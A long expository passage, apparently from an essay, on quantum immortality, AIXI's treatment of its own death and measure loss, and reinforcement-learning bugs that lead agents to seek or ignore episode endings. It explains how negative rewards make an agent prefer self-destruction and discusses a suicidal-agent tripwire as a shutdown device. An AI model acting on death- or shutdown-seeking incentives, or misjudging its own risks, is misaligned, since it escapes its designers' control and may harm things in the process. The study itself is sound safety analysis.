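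This reply has a serious drawback. If an option would kill Ruth on every branch, conditioning on survival requires her to divide 0 by 0, so the method gives no answer. Yet nearly anyone with a good life ahead would prefer 0.6 to certain death. Ruth can know that she prefers living to certain death, and so ranks oblivion below living, without settling the physics. She doesn't need to decide whether some successor always survives if many worlds is true, as a believer might say.

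### Half as much of Ruth

Mallah traces the disagreement to a confusion between two quantities. The measure of an outcome is the amount of consciousness that experiences it, which he takes to be proportional to branch weight. Its effective probability is its measure divided by the total measure:

effective probability = measure of the outcome ÷ total measure

In an ordinary experiment the total measure stays the same, so an outcome's measure and its effective probability rise and fall together. When some outcomes are fatal, the total shrinks. After ten rounds with the device, the effective probability that any remaining Ruth is alive is still 1, but the total measure has fallen to 1/1,024 of what it was. Mallah thinks believers in quantum immortality should look at the total measure instead of the effective probability.

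He compares this case with a universe that has no quantum branching but is so large that it contains many exact copies of Ruth on distant planets. Each copy faces an ordinary gamble, and half of them die. No copy should feel safe just because others will survive elsewhere.

Mallah then supposes that the losers live for several minutes after the result, knowing that they will die, which everyone agrees would be terrible. After those minutes, the survivors are exactly like the survivors of an instant version, so he concludes that the instant version leaves things no better. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that consciousness passes from the dead to the living. It doesn't show that instant death is just as bad, since someone could say that the minutes of waiting were the only bad part.

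The philosopher Paul Tappenden has argued that a person's expectations may stop following branch weights when death is possible. Mallah replies that the surviving branches would then have to gain consciousness whenever the person died in another branch, although nothing physical passes between branches.

Mallah admits that rationality alone doesn't determine what people should care about. The gamble is worth 0.5 to Ruth if she cares about the total good across her branches, and 1 if she cares only about the average among her surviving successors. He reports that all the believers he discussed this with wanted more measure, which is informal evidence at best.

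A better reason to reject the average is that deaths can raise it. Suppose Ruth will have a wonderful day worth 1 on half her branches and a pleasant day worth 0.9 on the other half. Her average is 0.95. If she died at the start of every pleasant day, her average across the branches where she survives would rise to 1, but this would not be an improvement.

### When conditioning on survival is harmless

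*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* gives its strongest defence of the believers when it distinguishes two meanings of "What should I expect?" Ruth may be asking what will happen, in which case she should use the ordinary weights. Or she may be asking in which futures she will find herself. The paper treats this second question as asking what her successors should expect to experience, given that she will have some. Branches without a successor are irrelevant to that question, so she discards them instead of scoring them at 0. Similarly, a couple wondering what sort of home they could give a child can ignore the futures in which they have no child.

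The conditional question is fine in itself, but Ruth goes wrong if she uses the answer to choose between options that affect whether she survives. Suppose the couple can pay for an expensive fertility treatment that works half the time or a cheap one that works one time in a hundred. The cheap treatment would leave them more money for the child's home. If they considered only what home their child would have, they would choose the cheap treatment and almost certainly remain childless.

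Conditioning on survival is harmless when every option gives the same chance of survival and differs only in what the survivor receives. If Ruth has an 80% chance of reaching 70 whichever of two pensions she buys, and one would then pay 10 and the other 12, they are worth 8 and 9.6 when she counts every outcome. They are worth 10 and 12 when she conditions on survival, so the second pension is better either way. In the original choice, her chance of survival is 1/2 with the gamble and 1 with the safe option, so conditioning changes the ranking by doubling the gamble's value and leaving the safe option's value the same.

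The paper also makes a psychological argument from its story about fusion reactors that should have destroyed the world long ago. It predicts that people who had lived beside the reactors for decades would stop being afraid, and that even those who first expected to die would come to expect survival. It argues that if no fact settles which attitude is right, the one people can live with has an advantage.

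But only the survivors have had time to change their attitudes, and they are a tiny part of the original population by weight. The paper replies that the survivors can't be mistaken if there is no fact to be mistaken about. It concedes that agents who expect to survive look less rational from the outside, because they are more willing to sacrifice themselves for trivial gains. Anyone deciding whether to take such a gamble has good reason to care about that.

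### Predictions that assume survival

The step leads to even stranger results in forecasting. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin describe a man who doesn't know the tenth digit of pi. He guesses it and goes to sleep, and then someone tosses seven coins. He will wake only if his guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. His guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128.

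His forecast depends on whether he rescales, and when.

| Method | He wakes | His guess was right | All seven coins land heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every outcome | 10.7% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Rescale once, across all outcomes | 100% | 93% | 7% |
| Rescale separately for a right guess and a wrong guess | 100% | 10% | 90% |

If he rescales once, he should be 93% sure of a digit of pi before he goes to sleep, only because his life depends on it. If he rescales separately, he learns nothing about pi, but he should expect seven fair coins to land heads. Miller and Turchin discuss both results and are comfortable with neither. They also suggest that a believer in quantum immortality may have to give up estimating such probabilities. The first row contains no paradox, because the man will probably die and his guess is as good as any other.

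Miller and Turchin apply the puzzle to someone who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. They suppose a 10% chance that this fear is mistaken and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity survives through extraordinary luck. If the pessimist rescales once to leave out extinction, the probability that the fear is mistaken rises to 93%, although the pessimist has learned nothing new about AI.

They also suggest that signs of future survival might already be visible in the news. For example, a war over Taiwan could slow the development of AI by cutting off the supply of chips, so a believer might expect to live in a world where such a war is likely. They call this a "future anthropic shadow" and admit that they haven't proved it exists. The original anthropic shadow concerned past disasters that had already removed some observers. The people a future disaster would kill are still alive and reading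 the same news as everyone else, so today's observers are not a selected group.

Turchin uses the same step to argue for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He supposes that he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 2100 through cryonics and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of living that long naturally. So if he is alive in 2100, it is almost certainly because of cryonics. He thinks quantum immortality or something similar is about 50% likely, and concludes that his chance of successful cryopreservation is also about 50%. His claim about what would explain his being alive in 2100 is correct, but it doesn't show how likely he is to survive. If 1,000 people sign up, then by his figures about one of them will wake.

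### Müller's endless sequence of states

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) presents a theory in which experience never ends, and it doesn't start from many worlds. He uses a string of zeros and ones to represent an observer's state at one moment, including everything in memory and everything the senses are receiving. The next state is the same string with one more digit.

The chance of each digit comes from its algorithmic probability, which is roughly the probability that a general-purpose computer running a random program will print that digit next, given that it has printed the string so far. As with AIXI, short programs count for more, so digits that continue a simple pattern get a high probability. But for Müller, these probabilities are the actual chances of what happens to the observer, not merely beliefs.

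Müller's theory doesn't assume an external world, but he proves that, in the long run, an observer's experiences will look like those of someone living in a world with simple, computable laws. Two observers, Alice and Bob, can usually share such a world. The chances that Alice's world gives for Bob's next state will normally be close to the chances that govern what Bob himself experiences.

The two sets of chances can differ when Bob is about to die. Müller imagines a meteorite that has a 99% chance of hitting Bob and a 1% chance of missing him. In Alice's world, the probabilities of Bob's possible next states add to only 0.01. But Müller postulates that every state has a next state, so the 99% doesn't affect what Bob experiences. Müller calls this subjective immortality.

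Bob's body is mortal, and Alice will probably outlive it. Bob may not continue in Alice's world. If his chance of surviving there is small enough, other programs that also fit his memories can determine what he experiences next, and Müller's model doesn't specify what that would be.

In this model Bob would remember his earlier life, because the string can only grow. Müller thinks this is probably an artefact of a model in which nobody can forget anything. If the meteorite erased Bob's memory, his path through the possible states might start again from the beginning. He adds that ideas like quantum suicide probably don't work in his theory.

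Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, keeps the postulate that another state always follows, and still lists forgetting as an unsolved problem. He also argues that switching off a simulation that receives no information from outside would leave its inhabitants essentially unaffected, because the chances of their next states depend only on their present states. He advises a dying patient who hopes to wake up in a simulation to "be hopeful", but says that a complicated, made-to-order paradise is an unlikely destination. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the approach as an active research programme, not a settled solution.

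Müller's theory is more systematic than the usual case for quantum immortality, but it doesn't provide an independent reason to leave death out of a forecast. The theory implies endless experience because it postulates that every state has a successor. Someone who thinks experience depends on a working brain in an independent world will reject that postulate. Müller hopes that success in predicting ordinary physics would make the theory more credible in cases nobody can check from outside, such as death. But that success couldn't support this postulate, because a version of the theory in which some states have no successor would fit everything anyone has ever observed equally well.

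## What AIXI believes and prefers about its own end

Müller's observers never end, because he postulates that another state always follows. AIXI uses similar probabilities without that postulate, and its measure loss allows for the possibility that nothing comes next. Because AIXI is defined exactly, we can calculate what value it assigns to an ending, what it learns by surviving, and whether its forecasts include its own end.

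### Programs that fall silent

Suppose AIXI has only three hypotheses left, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first program predicts that the camera will show a light room next, and the second predicts a dark one. The third runs forever without printing anything. AIXI gives the light room a probability of 1/2 and the dark room 1/4. The remaining 1/4, which is assigned to no percept, is the measure loss.

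Nobody can exclude programs like the third in general, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Listing all the programs is easy, but no algorithm can work out which of them will keep producing predictions. This is closely related to the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So AIXI has to consider the programs that stop producing predictions along with all the others.

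The shortfall was therefore already a by-product of the mathematics when Martin and colleagues first connected it with death. Their way of modelling death is very general, because whatever chance of dying you assign to each step, some environment has exactly those measure losses.

### An ending worth exactly zero

A programmer would more naturally represent death as a state the agent enters and never leaves. Martin and colleagues prove that the two approaches lead to the same behaviour if that state has a reward of 0.

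For any environment that can stop, one can construct a second that can't. When the first would have stopped, the second sends a death percept with reward 0 and repeats it at every later step, whatever the agent does. The chance of entering this death state at a given step equals the first environment's measure loss at that step.

If an agent gets a reward of 1 now, then has a 0.9 chance of getting another 1 and a 0.1 chance of ending, its expected total, ignoring discounting, is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. In the second environment, the death percept adds 0.1 × 0, so the total is still 1.9. The general proof works the same way. A policy's value is a sum over possible histories, with each reward multiplied by its probability and its discount. Histories without the death percept have the same probabilities in both environments, so they contribute the same amounts. Histories with the death percept exist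 only in the second environment, and the percept adds nothing to the sum, so every policy has the same value in both.

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia makes a similar proposal. AIXI's hypotheses print zeros and ones, and Xia would add a third symbol, 2, to represent death, then delete every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2. Rob B replies, as he does about programs that halt, that the special rule makes a program longer, so AIXI would hardly ever expect a 2. The equivalence proof implies that Xia's symbol would not change AIXI's choices if it had a reward of 0 and the same probability as silence. But Rob B's objection is about the size of that probability, which the proof does not determine.

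The proof also shows that, for AIXI, "death is nothing" means that being dead has a value of zero. An Epicurean can decline to assign it any value, but AIXI's equations sum rewards, and a reward that never arrives adds nothing to the sum. The zero follows from this calculation and isn't written explicitly in the agent's code.

Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an unlimited lifetime counts rewards only in histories that never end, so it "conditions on surviving forever". They give the example of a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a reward of, say, 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. The original agent chooses the 0.01, because an ending cancels all the rewards before it. A revised version counts each reward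 when it arrives, so it loses only future rewards by dying, and it chooses the 1.

Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether real environments end. They recommend the revision mainly because a computer with unlimited time can converge on nearly optimal choices for the revised agent, which isn't always possible for the original. Martin and colleagues use the revised version, as do the calculations below unless otherwise noted.

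### When the agent prefers to die

If an agent knows exactly how its environment works, and one of its actions is certain to end it immediately, that action is worth 0 because no reward can follow it. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent will avoid the deadly one. If all rewards are negative, every other action is worth less than 0, so the agent will choose to die. Martin and colleagues prove both results.

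Moving AIXI's rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, because death implicitly has a reward of 0 both before and after the shift. Adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss would play the same moves if it got 0 for a win and −1 for a loss. Doubling every reward doesn't change how death ranks for AIXI, since twice zero is still zero.

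The theorems cover only certain death, and AIXI is never certain that it will die. Some of its programs always predict another percept, so its measure loss never reaches 1. But AIXI still implicitly assigns death a reward of zero. When rewards are negative, it therefore counts a higher chance of death as an advantage of an action, and weighs this against the action's other effects.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. Most proposals for a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI down when it becomes dangerous, require someone to specify a condition the AI must not violate, and a clever enough AI might find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would have its own reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, and so might never improve itself into something more dangerous. But an agent that wants its percepts to stop has no reason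 to care what else it destroys in the process. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would be a risk in its own right, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

### How surviving changes its beliefs

AIXI has to learn about its environment. Martin and colleagues compare two of its hypotheses. One is the true environment, which can end. The other is a safe twin, which is the same environment rescaled so that it never stops but still sends the same percepts in the same proportions.

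Whenever a percept arrives, AIXI updates its odds on the true environment against the twin by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (1 − measure loss of the true environment at that step)

For example, if the true environment has a 0.3 chance of stopping at a step, it gives every possible percept 0.7 times the probability that the twin gives it. So when a percept arrives, the odds of the true environment against the twin fall to 0.7 of what they were. The same rule applies to the robot with the lever. A faulty lever has a measure loss of 1/2, so each pull the robot survives halves the odds of a fault. A step without risk leaves the odds unchanged.

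AIXI experiences only histories in which it stays alive and infers from them that its environment is probably safe, which Martin and colleagues call an "observation selection effect". But survivorship bias can't explain this inference, because an observer who was never in danger would make it too. Suppose an engineer, as safe as Thomas's Martian, watches the robot from behind a thick window and starts with the same even odds of a fault. After the robot survives one pull, the engineer's probability of a fault also drops to 1/3.

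The engineer's belief that there is a fault can rise or fall. Before the pull, the robot has a 3/4 chance of surviving, which would lower the probability of a fault to 1/3, and a 1/4 chance of exploding, which would raise it to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the engineer's starting probability. The robot's belief can only fall, because the robot no longer exists in the cases where it would have risen. Its record therefore looks one-sided, even though each update is correct.

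AIXI can end up so wrong mostly because Martin and colleagues assume from the start that the true environment is risky. This is like asking only the last survivors on the dangerous planets, among the 2,048, how safe they feel. Similarly, someone who starts out thinking a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees ten heads in a row, will be almost sure it is two-headed. If we look only at people with fair coins, everyone who reaches this conclusion is mistaken, even though they reasoned correctly.

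How soon AIXI becomes complacent therefore depends on the starting odds. Suppose the twin's program is 20 bits longer than the true environment's, because it needs an extra rule to keep the percepts coming. Each extra bit halves its weight, so AIXI starts out favouring the true environment by about a million to one. The odds become even after 20 steps if each step carries a one-in-two risk of death, or after about 1,380 steps if the risk is 1%. In both cases, the agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of living that long. So when AIXI starts with sensible odds, it will almost always die before it becomes complacent. If Rob B is right that the twin's program is the shorter one, AIXI is complacent from the first step.

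Outside evidence is also less useful to AIXI than to the lever robot. The robot had only two hypotheses, so a wiring diagram that proved the fault showed which one was true. AIXI has a third, in which the lever is faulty exactly as the diagram shows but the percepts keep coming anyway. No diagram can count against that hypothesis, so AIXI can only give it a low prior weight, and only if the program that encodes it is long enough.

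### What the limit theorem is worth

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the next step tends to zero along the path it takes. This happens with probability 1, whatever the true risk, as long as a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities.

The proof bounds the difference between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's. The expected squared difference at each step, summed over all steps, is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the twin. These expected values are never negative and their sum is finite, so they must shrink towards zero. AIXI's predictions therefore approach the twin's, in which death has zero probability.

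The expected value at each step includes the chance that the agent is still alive. Suppose the true risk of death is 1% at every step. The agent then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and no chance of surviving forever. Even if it learned nothing and the squared difference were 1 at every step, the expected total would be finite, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In an environment like this, the theorem holds only because every run ends, and it gives no information about what AIXI believes while it is alive.

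The theorem is informative about agents with a real chance of living forever, but they have such a chance only if the danger fades quickly. For example, if the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 1/2 chance of never dying. The true risk then tends to zero, as AIXI believes it does.

A later theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* fits this reading. It covers environments that can end, and shows that the predictions of an agent like AIXI converge with probability 1 to those of the true environment, including its chance of ending. The proof adds an endless row of blanks to every run that stops, so that it becomes an infinite sequence, and then applies a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The result is compatible with that of Martin and colleagues, in which AIXI converges to the safe twin, because the risk of ending fades in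 runs that never end, so the true environment and its twin come to agree. In runs that do end, only blanks are eventually left to predict, and the agent's predictions of them are correct even though it no longer exists.

So neither theorem shows that AIXI is permanently deluded about its safety. The rule for updating the odds is more informative about a machine that will run for a limited time, because it holds at every step.

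### A cliff that AIXI has never tried

An agent can expect to go on living and still believe that some actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one that is always safe and one, jumping off a cliff, that is certain death. They assume that AIXI never jumps. The true environment has no measure loss on the path AIXI takes, so the odds between that environment and its safe twin never change. After a million safe steps, AIXI can be just as convinced that the cliff is deadly as it was at the start. If it kept taking risks and surviving, it would lose that conviction.

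Whether AIXI stays away from the edge depends on how much reward it expects from staying. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the cliff is deadly and a 10% chance that a reward of 1 per step, forever, lies at the bottom. Jumping then has an expected reward of 0.1 per step. AIXI will stay if the safe action gives 0.5 per step, but jump if it gives only 0.05. It has no reason to wait before jumping, because no evidence it could gather by waiting would change its mind about the cliff. This is the simplest form of the anvil problem, and here AIXI jumps even though it believes it will probably die.

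The safe twin does not determine what follows a jump off the cliff, because rescaling then means dividing 0 by 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines the twin so that it can continue in any way after that point. AIXI therefore has hypotheses that predict many different things after the jump, and can choose between them only by program length.

A belief that AIXI never tests can also be false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights under which the agent is nearly sure that it will get a reward of 0 forever if it departs from a particular routine. As long as the routine gives reasonably high rewards, the agent sticks to it and never learns that this belief is false. AIXI values an eternity of zero reward exactly as much as death, so the agent avoids harmless actions as if they were fatal. One remedy is to make the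 agent explore more, but exploring could kill it if some of the actions it avoids really are fatal.

### One gamble under four rules

Wyeth and Hutter question the assumption that a program that stops producing output is predicting death. If two out of ten weather forecasters hand in a blank sheet for tomorrow, they might think the world will end tonight, but more likely they have nothing to say. In the same way, AIXI's programs can be useful for prediction even if none of them literally describes the world. On this view, a program that stops producing output has stopped being useful, and the measure loss reflects ignorance.

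An agent could handle the missing probability in several ways. It could ignore the gap and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which is roughly what Solomonoff normalisation does. It could also treat the missing probability as belonging to some future it knows nothing about. Wyeth and Hutter develop this second option using imprecise probability, in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Here the set contains every way of dividing the missing probability among futures that continue. A cautious agent judges each action by its lowest expected value within the set.

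A "perilous" environment with two actions illustrates the problem. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The perilous action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-in-two chance that the run ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2 of its value, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1.

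The value of always choosing peril depends on what happens to the lost probability.

If an ending scores 0, the agent has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first payment, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on. Each chance equals the discount for that step, so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter give this figure, and an agent that uses it chooses the safe option.

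If the agent rescales, it treats every reward of 2 as certain. The value of peril is then 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so the agent chooses peril. A believer in quantum immortality makes the same calculation.

If the agent treats the lost probability as ignorance and assumes the worst, it still expects a reward of at least 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward in this environment. This assumed minimum contributes 1 to the total value, and the extra 1 whenever the reward is 2 contributes 1/3. The value is 4/3, and the agent again chooses peril despite its pessimism, because it never considers that it might receive nothing.

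Hutter's original definition gives a fourth answer, a value of 0, because it ignores all runs that end, and a run of perilous choices has no chance of going on forever. Leike and Hutter describe this rule as conditioning on survival, but it drops the runs that end without rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The agent therefore acts as if dying would wipe out everything it had earned, which is the opposite of quantum immortality, where rescaling makes an agent act as if it couldn't die.

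Now subtract 3 from every reward, so that the safe action pays −2 and the perilous one −1.

| What happens to the lost probability | Safe | Perilous | Safe, minus 3 | Perilous, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ending scores 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| The agent rescales | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| The agent assumes the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Only endless runs count | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

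The agents in the first and last rows reverse their choices because ending the run now spares them a long series of losses. The agents in the two middle rows expect a reward at every step, so the subtraction lowers every value by exactly 3 and the ranking stays the same. Both of these agents choose peril either way, so their stable ranking is little reason to prefer them.

The first agent can switch to the perilous action even when every reward is positive. If we subtract 0.6 instead of 3, the safe action gives a reward of 0.4 and the perilous one 1.4. Playing safe is then worth 0.4 and taking the risk about 0.47, so the agent takes the risk. It switches once we subtract more than 0.5. Keeping all rewards above zero therefore rules out an agent that seeks certain death, but not one that takes large risks for a modest gain.

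To undo the effect, the designer has to shift the zero score after an ending by the same amount as the other rewards. If each step after an ending scores −3, peril is worth 2/3 − 3, or −7/3, and the agent plays safe again. Wyeth and Hutter's more general version of AIXI allows this because it replaces the sum of rewards with any utility function that meets a continuity condition. Under the death reading, this function also has to score every history that stops, so the designer has to choose what an ending is worth instead of leaving it at zero by default.

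The ignorance reading agrees with the death reading if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the cautious value equals the standard one. AIXI's rewards usually range from 0 to 1, so we can't tell from its ordinary behaviour whether it fears death or merely expects the worst from the unknown. A computer can approximate the cautious value from below under fairly mild conditions, which is generally not possible for the death reading once rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that a well-motivated way of rescaling might be better.

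Rescaling is useful for pure prediction. In their earlier paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter consider a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Even in a trivial environment where each percept copies the previous action, an adversary can choose sequences of actions for which the variant never properly learns this pattern. With rescaling, it learns any environment without randomness, provided that the percepts continue. As with Ruth's gamble, rescaling causes problems only when an agent uses the rescaled numbers to choose between actions that carry different risks of ending.

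### Whether measure loss tracks real danger

All of this would matter more to engineers if AIXI's measure loss were higher when it was more likely to die. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide.

The probability AIXI assigns to its own end could differ from the actual danger. A program can get stuck in a loop for reasons that have nothing to do with the laboratory, and AIXI then assigns some probability to an ending although no danger exists. Even a program that simulates the laboratory and the anvil accurately needs a rule for what to print after the camera is destroyed. It might print nothing, or a black picture at every step. By the equivalence proof, a black picture with a reward of 0 forever has the same effect on AIXI's choices as no output. But if the program keeps printing the last reward from before the crash, AIXI will expect to receive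 that reward forever if it drops the anvil.

Rob B's claim that AIXI can't conclude that it will die is mostly compatible with a formula for AIXI's estimated chance of death, because the formula gives the probability that its percepts will stop. AIXI can assign a high probability to receiving no further percepts if the arm lets go of the anvil. That is enough to make it hold on, provided its rewards are positive and it expects nothing better from letting go. But AIXI has no hypothesis that the machine under the anvil is calculating its choices, so it might miss dangers that would be obvious to an agent that knew where its thinking took place.

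Bensinger wrote in the comments under his post that even a program that halts doesn't really predict a world without AIXI in it, but is closer to a prediction that everything comes to an end. This seems right for programs that halt, but not for those that run forever without printing. Such a program could simulate the laboratory for centuries after the crash, including people sweeping up the pieces, and print nothing because the simulated camera no longer exists. AIXI can include that future among its hypotheses, but it can't value anything that happens in it, because its rewards arrive only in percepts and that future has none.

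*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* separates two ways a run can stop. The environment may fail to send a percept, which the paper interprets as the end of the world, or the agent may fail to produce an action, which means the agent no longer exists. AIXI assigns probabilities only to the first, because it predicts its percepts but takes its ability to act for granted. An agent that also predicts its own actions can assign probability to the second, as measure loss in those predictions. An anvil falling on the processor is much more like this second kind of failure. Such an agent could learn from cases where hardware damage changed its actions, but it would still have no example of damage that stopped it permanently.

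## How to check trained systems for the same errors

AIXI has only one life, so it can't learn from a fatal mistake. Engineers usually avoid this problem by training agents in episodes, with software that resets the world after each one. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. When a simulated robot falls downstairs, its episode ends, but the learner is unharmed, like the engineer who watched the lever robot through a thick window. The learner records the fall and makes the robot less likely to fall next time.

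This protection can disappear. A robot that learns on its own processor during one long deployment can't learn from a fall that destroys the processor. A company that trains drones on the logs of drones that came back has no logs of the worst crashes. A simulator includes only the dangers that somebody programmed into it, and it probably leaves out the computer that runs the agent. Even when the learner receives a record of every ending, a small coding mistake can make it ignore the endings.

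### Endings and time limits in the learning target

Many learners estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ(1 − d)V

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the current value estimate for the next situation. The flag d is 1 if the step really ended the agent's run and 0 otherwise, so a true ending removes all future value.

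Suppose a robot at the top of the stairs earns 1 point per step for standing still, and γ is 0.9. Standing there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Stepping off earns 2 points and destroys the robot, so the correct target is 2. If the programmer leaves out d, the learner adds 0.9 times its estimate for the bottom of the stairs. No recorded step starts there, so nothing corrects that estimate, and a neural network may well give it the same 10 as the top. The target for stepping off is then 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is more than the 10 for standing still, so the robot steps off.

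The result is worse if the software resets the robot and records the first picture of the next episode as what followed the fall. Falling then appears to return the robot to the top without penalty. The robot can repeat this for 2 points each time, so the estimated value climbs to 20.

Time limits can cause the opposite mistake. Engineers often cut episodes short so that the agent practises from many starting positions. If the robot is still standing when time runs out, d should be 0, because nothing has happened to it.

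| Last step of the episode | Correct d | Correct target | Faulty target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls, and the code leaves out d | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Time runs out, and the code sets d to 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

If each episode lasts ten steps and the robot can't see a clock, one update in ten contains the second mistake. The estimated value of standing still then settles at about 5.3 instead of 10. If stepping off the stairs earned 6 points, the robot would now do it, because the false deaths have lowered its estimate for standing still to less than 6.

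In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explained that the right way to treat a time limit depends on the task. If the task really lasts for a fixed time, the limit is a true ending, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in a fixed time, and it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, when falling over could no longer lower its score.

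If the time limit is only a convenience during training, the learner should still count the value of what would have come after it. With this correction, a robot that trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues also built a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move subtracted 1 point and episodes lasted three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time, while the corrected one headed for the goal worth 50 from everywhere on the grid.

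An engineer can check this by printing the targets for a few final steps of each kind. An agent trained with a missing d walks into fatal situations whenever there is a reward on the way. Treating time limits as deaths makes an agent short-sighted, or reckless near the end of the period if it can see a clock. It can also make training unstable in ways that are easy to blame on something else. Earlier researchers had found that, in one grid task, learning got much worse when the learner kept a large store of old steps to practise on. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the problem, but once they corrected the handling of time limits, the size of the store hardly mattered.

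### Rewards that lengthen or shorten episodes

A correct flag sets the value of everything after an ending to zero, so the sign of the other rewards matters, as it does for AIXI. This problem is easy to miss in imitation learning, where nobody writes the rewards by hand. In a common method, a second network called the discriminator gives each of the agent's steps a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the step looks like an expert's. The agent gets more reward for steps with a higher D.

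*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for turning the discriminator's output, D, into a reward can matter more than the expert's example. One popular formula, −log(1 − D), never gives a negative reward. In the paper's smallest example, the expert goes from a start through a halfway point to a goal, while a slower agent returns from the halfway point to the start once before finishing. The step from the start to the halfway point earns about 0.30, the step back about 0, and the final step about 0.48. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the slower one 1.06. The agent therefore has a reason to keep returning to the start, although the discriminator correctly gives it almost nothing for the step back.

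Another formula, log D, never gives a positive reward, so each step lowers the agent's total reward and the agent can avoid further losses by ending the episode. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Most rewards are therefore negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early instead of copying the expert.

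Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a robot can do from the sign of the reward alone. They gave the hopping robot an untrained discriminator, which put D at 0.5 for every step, so the robot received the same positive reward whatever it did, as long as it stayed up. It still reached about a third of the expert's score without learning anything from the expert. The bias toward survival helped because staying up is most of the skill in that task.

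The same bias affected a task in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations, but an agent with the always-positive reward completely failed to imitate them. It succeeded once Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator also learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. That reward is good if experts usually end their episodes by reaching the goal and bad if they avoid ending them. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, a follow-up study from 2021, describes the extra work this fix creates for engineers, who have to wrap each environment in code that adds the final state and turns a finite task into an endless one.

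These errors would show up in behaviour as an arm that hovers beside the block without touching it, or a walking robot that dives to the floor in its first second. A useful test is to replace the learned reward with a constant and retrain the agent. If it does nearly as well, its success comes from the sign of the reward and not from the demonstrations.

### Imagined futures that never end

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what their actions will lead to, and practise inside its predictions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented a well-known agent of this kind, DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. From each imagined situation, its model predicts the reward and also a continuation flag c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends.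 The learner trains this prediction on real episodes, where it knows which steps were the last. Leaving out some averaging, the imagined total is:

imagined total = r + γc × (imagined total from the next step)

DreamerV3 uses a γ of 0.997. Suppose crossing a rotten bridge earns 1 point, the far side is worth 10, and the bridge collapses half the time. With the flag, the bridge is worth 1 + 0.997 × 0.5 × 10, or about 6, averaged over many imagined crossings. Without the flag, it is worth about 11. If a detour is worth 8, the agent takes it only if it has the flag.

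A model without the flag plans as if it couldn't end, because its training data leave out fatal steps. It learns to predict the next situation from pairs of successive situations, and a fatal step has no next situation to complete a pair. The model's predictions are therefore conditioned on survival, though the engineers may not have intended this. They can safely omit the flag if the recordings continue after a failure, for example with the robot lying at the bottom of the stairs and receiving no reward.

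Continuation flags are still in use. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), a Dreamer variant that changes how the model learns to represent its observations, lists a continuation predictor among its components. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as predicting rewards and continuation probabilities.

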